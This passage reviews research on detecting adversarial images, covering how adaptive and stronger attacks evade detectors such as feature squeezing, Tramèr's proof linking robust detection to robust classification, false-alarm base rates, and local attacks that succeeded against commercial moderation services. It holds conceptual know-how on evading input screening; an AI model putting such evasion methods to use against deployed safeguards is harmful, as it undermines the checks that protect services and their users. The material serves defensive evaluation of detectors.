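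One of the other detectors seemed to work on MNIST only because the pixels around the edge of a digit picture are almost always 0 and attacks tend to disturb them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector could not distinguish clean images from adversarial ones there. NIC's perfect score on Tiny ImageNet may also be due to how that dataset was made.

An adaptive test can easily be too weak. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the uncertainty detector, it still caught 60% of the images. They then rewrote the attack's objective, and 98% of attempts succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly secure. The adaptive tests of AEPecker and TaintRadar have the same limitation, and later attackers sometimes evaded Blacklight after its inventors had failed to.

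Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Attackers could train their own copy of the detector on different images, then make images that fool the copy. Against the network that takes inner layers as input, 84% of these images also fooled the defender's version, and the share rose to 98% when the attacker allowed 28% more distortion.

These attackers could generally use the gradients of the classifier or of a close copy. An attacker who can only query the classifier has a harder task, and one who must also keep the change within a region such as a dog's face has fewer pixels to work with. No published study seems to measure how much harder these limits make it to evade a detector.

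### Feature squeezing against stronger attacks

In Xu and colleagues' own test, feature squeezing resisted an adaptive attacker fairly well. They varied the rounding threshold at random. An attacker who prepared for three thresholds at once succeeded in 46.5% of untargeted attempts, and many of the altered images were unrecognisable.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* reports a later, more successful attack on a detector that combines rounding with median smoothing. The attack succeeded on every image tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the changes had a mean L2 size of 0.60, compared with about 0.21 for a classifier without the defence, and were still hard to see. The altered images had a mean suspicion score of 0.168, while the clean originals had a mean of 0.225. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because on average it would have flagged the clean images first.

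He et al. also combined three of the detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study and raised an alarm if any of them did. This increased the mean L2 perturbation an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors tended to miss the same images. For example, 92% of the images made to evade the network that reads inner layers also evaded kernel density, although only 18% of those made to evade kernel density also evaded the network. A service that combines several single-image detectors may gain less than their separate rates suggest. Adding a stateful detector might help more, since it uses different information.

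In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) found that an attacker can evade the detector without including it in the search. They ran standard white-box attacks at stronger settings on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The main setting in the CW attack is the margin by which the wrong label's raw score must exceed the others. The table gives their untargeted CIFAR-10 results against a detector with three squeezers: 5-bit rounding, the 2×2 median and non-local smoothing.

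| Required margin | Attacks that succeeded | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Xu and colleagues had tested the attack with a margin of 10, the easiest of the four margins to detect. When the model misclassifies an image with more confidence, squeezing the image tends not to change the result.

The Saliency Attack may escape for the opposite reason, because it stops when the model barely favours a wrong class. If so, feature squeezing works best on mistakes of moderate confidence, and an attacker can evade it with mistakes of higher or lower confidence. This remains a guess about the Saliency Attack, since neither of these later studies used ImageNet photographs or localised changes.

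### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Researchers often turned to detection because making a classifier label adversarial images correctly had proved difficult. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that any detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust up to ε/2.

"Robust" has a strict meaning here. The system must label the clean image correctly without raising an alarm. For every altered version within ε, it must either give the right label or raise an alarm. The new classifier works as follows:

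1. Run the detector on the submitted image. If there is no alarm, use the label it gives.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of the submitted one for an image that raises no alarm, and use that image's label.

Suppose the detector is robust up to 0.05 and an attacker has changed a photograph of a beagle by 0.025. If the altered photograph raises an alarm, the search in step 2 must find an image that doesn't, because the clean original is within 0.025 and raises no alarm. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 0.025 from the altered photograph and therefore at most 0.05 from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so an image that raises no alarm must have the label "beagle".

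The proof also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector of attacks up to ε. The detector flags an image if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently. If an attack within ε escaped this test, the image halfway between the original and the altered version would need both the right label and the wrong one, which is impossible.

Neither method is practical. For a 256 by 256 colour image and a distance of 0.025, the search covers about 13 possible settings for each of 196,608 values, so the number of combinations has about 219,000 digits.

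#### Using the result to check claims

The proof is more useful for checking whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr subtracts a detector's false-positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% to get the minimum robust accuracy that the published figures imply. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for attacks with an L2 distance of up to 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% at half that distance.

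The detection rates reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best then available. For example, feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied a robust accuracy of at least 67% at an L2 distance of 0.5, when the best classifier reached 54%. The most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have lowered these rates, since most of the detectors' inventors had tested only fixed attacks.

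This is evidence against the claims but does not refute them. A detector could be as good as its inventors say if unlimited computation makes robust classification much easier, though Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are more likely to be limited by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory well. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier was robust on 39% of images for changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, and one such detector was robust on 37% for changes of up to 8 steps.

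On ImageNet, a detector robust to every change within the Saliency Attack's limit of 0.05, or about 13 steps, would imply a classifier robust to changes of about 6 steps. The ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 30% at 5 steps and 5% at 13. Such a detector would therefore be a major advance, but a service might settle for one that catches only the attacks people actually use.

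A defender against local attacks also has less to guard against, but the proof requires a measure of distance in which two changes combined are never larger than the sum of their sizes. Tramèr notes that patch size doesn't meet this requirement, because a small patch in the top left of a picture and another in the bottom right together make a change that no small patch could cover. L-infinity distance inside a fixed mask does meet it, so the argument should extend to faint changes on the main object, provided that the attack doesn't alter the mask.

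### When both sides adapt

The Saliency Attack deserves the same scrutiny as the detectors. Dai and colleagues did not adjust feature squeezing for the attack, and they trained their steganalysis classifier on seven attacks at once. Any claim that the attack resists detection should allow for a defender who adapts to it, either by training on the Saliency Attack alone or by inspecting only the salient region.

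The attacker can then adapt. On MNIST, the two classifiers in Carlini and Wagner's study caught about 98% of the attacks they had been trained to recognise, but an attacker who knew about them evaded them every time. If a defender checks only the main object, an attacker using the Saliency Attack can target the background instead, where more than half of attempts still succeeded within the visibility cut-off. The attack needed more queries there, so the defender would still have made it harder.

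The result depends heavily on who moves last. A fair test would settle that beforehand, along with several other conditions:

- **False alarms.** Every attack should face the same threshold, set on clean images that are not in the test. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the whole curve.
- **Success.** An attempt should count only if it produces a wrong label, raises no alarm and stays within limits on strength, visibility and queries. The rate should be a share of all attempts, including failures.
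- **Knowledge.** The attacker may or may not know the type of detector, have a copy of it, or see when it raises an alarm. The defender may or may not have examples of the attack.
- **Effort.** Each side should have a stated budget, such as the number of training photographs for the defender and the number of queries for the attacker.
- **Images and classifiers.** Both sides should face new photographs, and preferably more than one collection and classifier, so that a quirk like MNIST's border doesn't decide the result.

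Dai and colleagues met some of these conditions, since they used the same L-infinity limit for most attacks and reported success rates alongside detection rates. They also published their code, which makes a follow-up easier. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the inventors had not released their code.

### One attack in ten thousand images

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, even if its detection rate was measured correctly. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial. In Dai and colleagues' test, feature squeezing caught 21.2% of adversarial images, but they don't report its false-positive rate. If it caught the same share here and wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it would raise about 21 true alarms and 50,000 false ones.

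The share of alarms that are real is

share = pD / [ pD + (1 − p)F ]

where p is the share of images that are adversarial, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The table shows how the result changes with D and F while p stays at 1 in 10,000.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.2% | 5% | 21 | 49,995 | 1 in 2,359 |
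| 21.2% | 1% | 21 | 9,999 | 1 in 473 |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 1 in 501 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

With 5% false positives, even a detector that catches every attack raises about 500 false alarms per attack. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each flagged image, checking the flags from a million submissions would take about 139 hours and find 21 attacks in the first case or 100 in the third.

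Such a detector could still be useful if an alarm triggers only a mild response, such as running a slower detector on the flagged images or withholding the detailed scores. Refusing 5% of honest customers' pictures would be much harder to justify.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and there seems to be no published estimate for a real service. If 1 image in 100 were adversarial, about 1 alarm in 24 would be real at the rates in the first row. The share of adversarial images also depends on where the attacker runs the attack. A hundred successful Saliency Attacks run against the service itself would send it about 195,000 queries, so attack traffic would no longer be rare. The 1 in 10,000 example better fits a service that receives only finished adversarial images, such as those an attacker prepared on another copy of the classifier.

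### What is known about deployed services

Dai and colleagues justify their interest in detection partly by stating that online services "usually integrate detectors into their services to detect anomalous inputs". They cite *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* by Li, Ji and colleagues (2019; not the groups behind Blacklight and TaintRadar), which doesn't support the claim. The "detectors" in its title are the targets of the attacks, content-moderation models for detecting violence, pornography and politicians in pictures. Li and colleagues discuss screening images for attacks only as a possible defence and a subject for future work.

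This source is not evidence that services usually screen their inputs, though some may well do so without saying so. It does show that local attacks worked on commercial systems at the time. Li and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. One of their attacks uses a segmentation model to find the person or face in a picture, then searches that region for pixels to change. It chooses the region in a similar way to the Saliency Attack, but sets pixels to extreme values. The table gives its success rates on pictures that the service labelled correctly before the attack.

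| Service | Violence | Politicians | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 100% | 60% | 34% |
| Alibaba | 72% | 46% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure | – | – | 54% |

The attack on Baidu's violence model changed only 38 pixels and used 200 queries on average. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on free trial allowances, so whatever protection the services had didn't prevent these attacks. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies, and the results may no longer hold.

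The services' most effective protection against the local search may have been their limited output. Li and colleagues couldn't use the search on Google's service because it returned words such as "LIKELY" instead of numerical scores. The Saliency Attack also relies on small differences in scores and would probably fail for the same reason. But a second attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and restores pixels step by step, still got past Google's pornography model on 78% of pictures.

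#### A recent test under more realistic conditions

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, judge attacks by three properties they consider important in practice: whether the altered image survives compression, escapes automatic detection and looks normal to people. They attacked their own classifier, not a commercial service, although the subtitle refers to "the real world". Their detector is a simple classifier trained on the frequencies in each image, with 150 adversarial images per attack.

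They also introduce ECLIPSE, an attack that uses a substitute model's saliency map to select which parts of a picture to change. It smooths its changes and can alter each value by up to 0.1 in this test, twice the Saliency Attack's limit. It can spread to the whole picture if it runs out of useful pixels in the marked region.

Panebianco and colleagues report detection as an AUC, which is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector had an AUC of 0.96 for Square Attack, 0.63 for SimBA and 0.50 for ECLIPSE. Without the saliency map, the AUC for ECLIPSE rose to 0.71. This suggests concentrating a change on the important region can help an attack evade a frequency-based detector too, though a detector trained on more images might do better.

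The detector caught only 1% of the attacks in the ECLIPSE test. It still labelled 87% of images correctly, presumably because most of the test images were clean.

JPEG compression could hinder the Saliency Attack more than these detectors do. Many websites convert uploaded pictures to JPEG, which removes fine detail. After compression, the classifier kept almost all of its confidence in the wrong label for only 18.7% of ECLIPSE images, 15.3% of Square Attack images and 2.0% of SimBA images. Panebianco and colleagues also report an 89% success rate for ECLIPSE after compression, but that figure counts images for which confidence fell by less than 0.3, and the classifier may have returned to the correct label for some of them.

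The Saliency Attack stops when the image is only just misclassified, so even slight compression afterwards, for example when someone else shares the picture, could restore the correct label. If the service compresses every query, the search already accounts for that compression. There seems to be no published test of whether compression after the search undoes the attack.

Human reviewers also produce false positives. Panebianco and colleagues asked 127 people to rate how altered pictures looked, with changes limited to 0.05. For ECLIPSE, 62.6% of ratings were "not altered" or "slightly visible", compared with 8.9% for Square Attack. People who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of every kind of picture, including unaltered ones.
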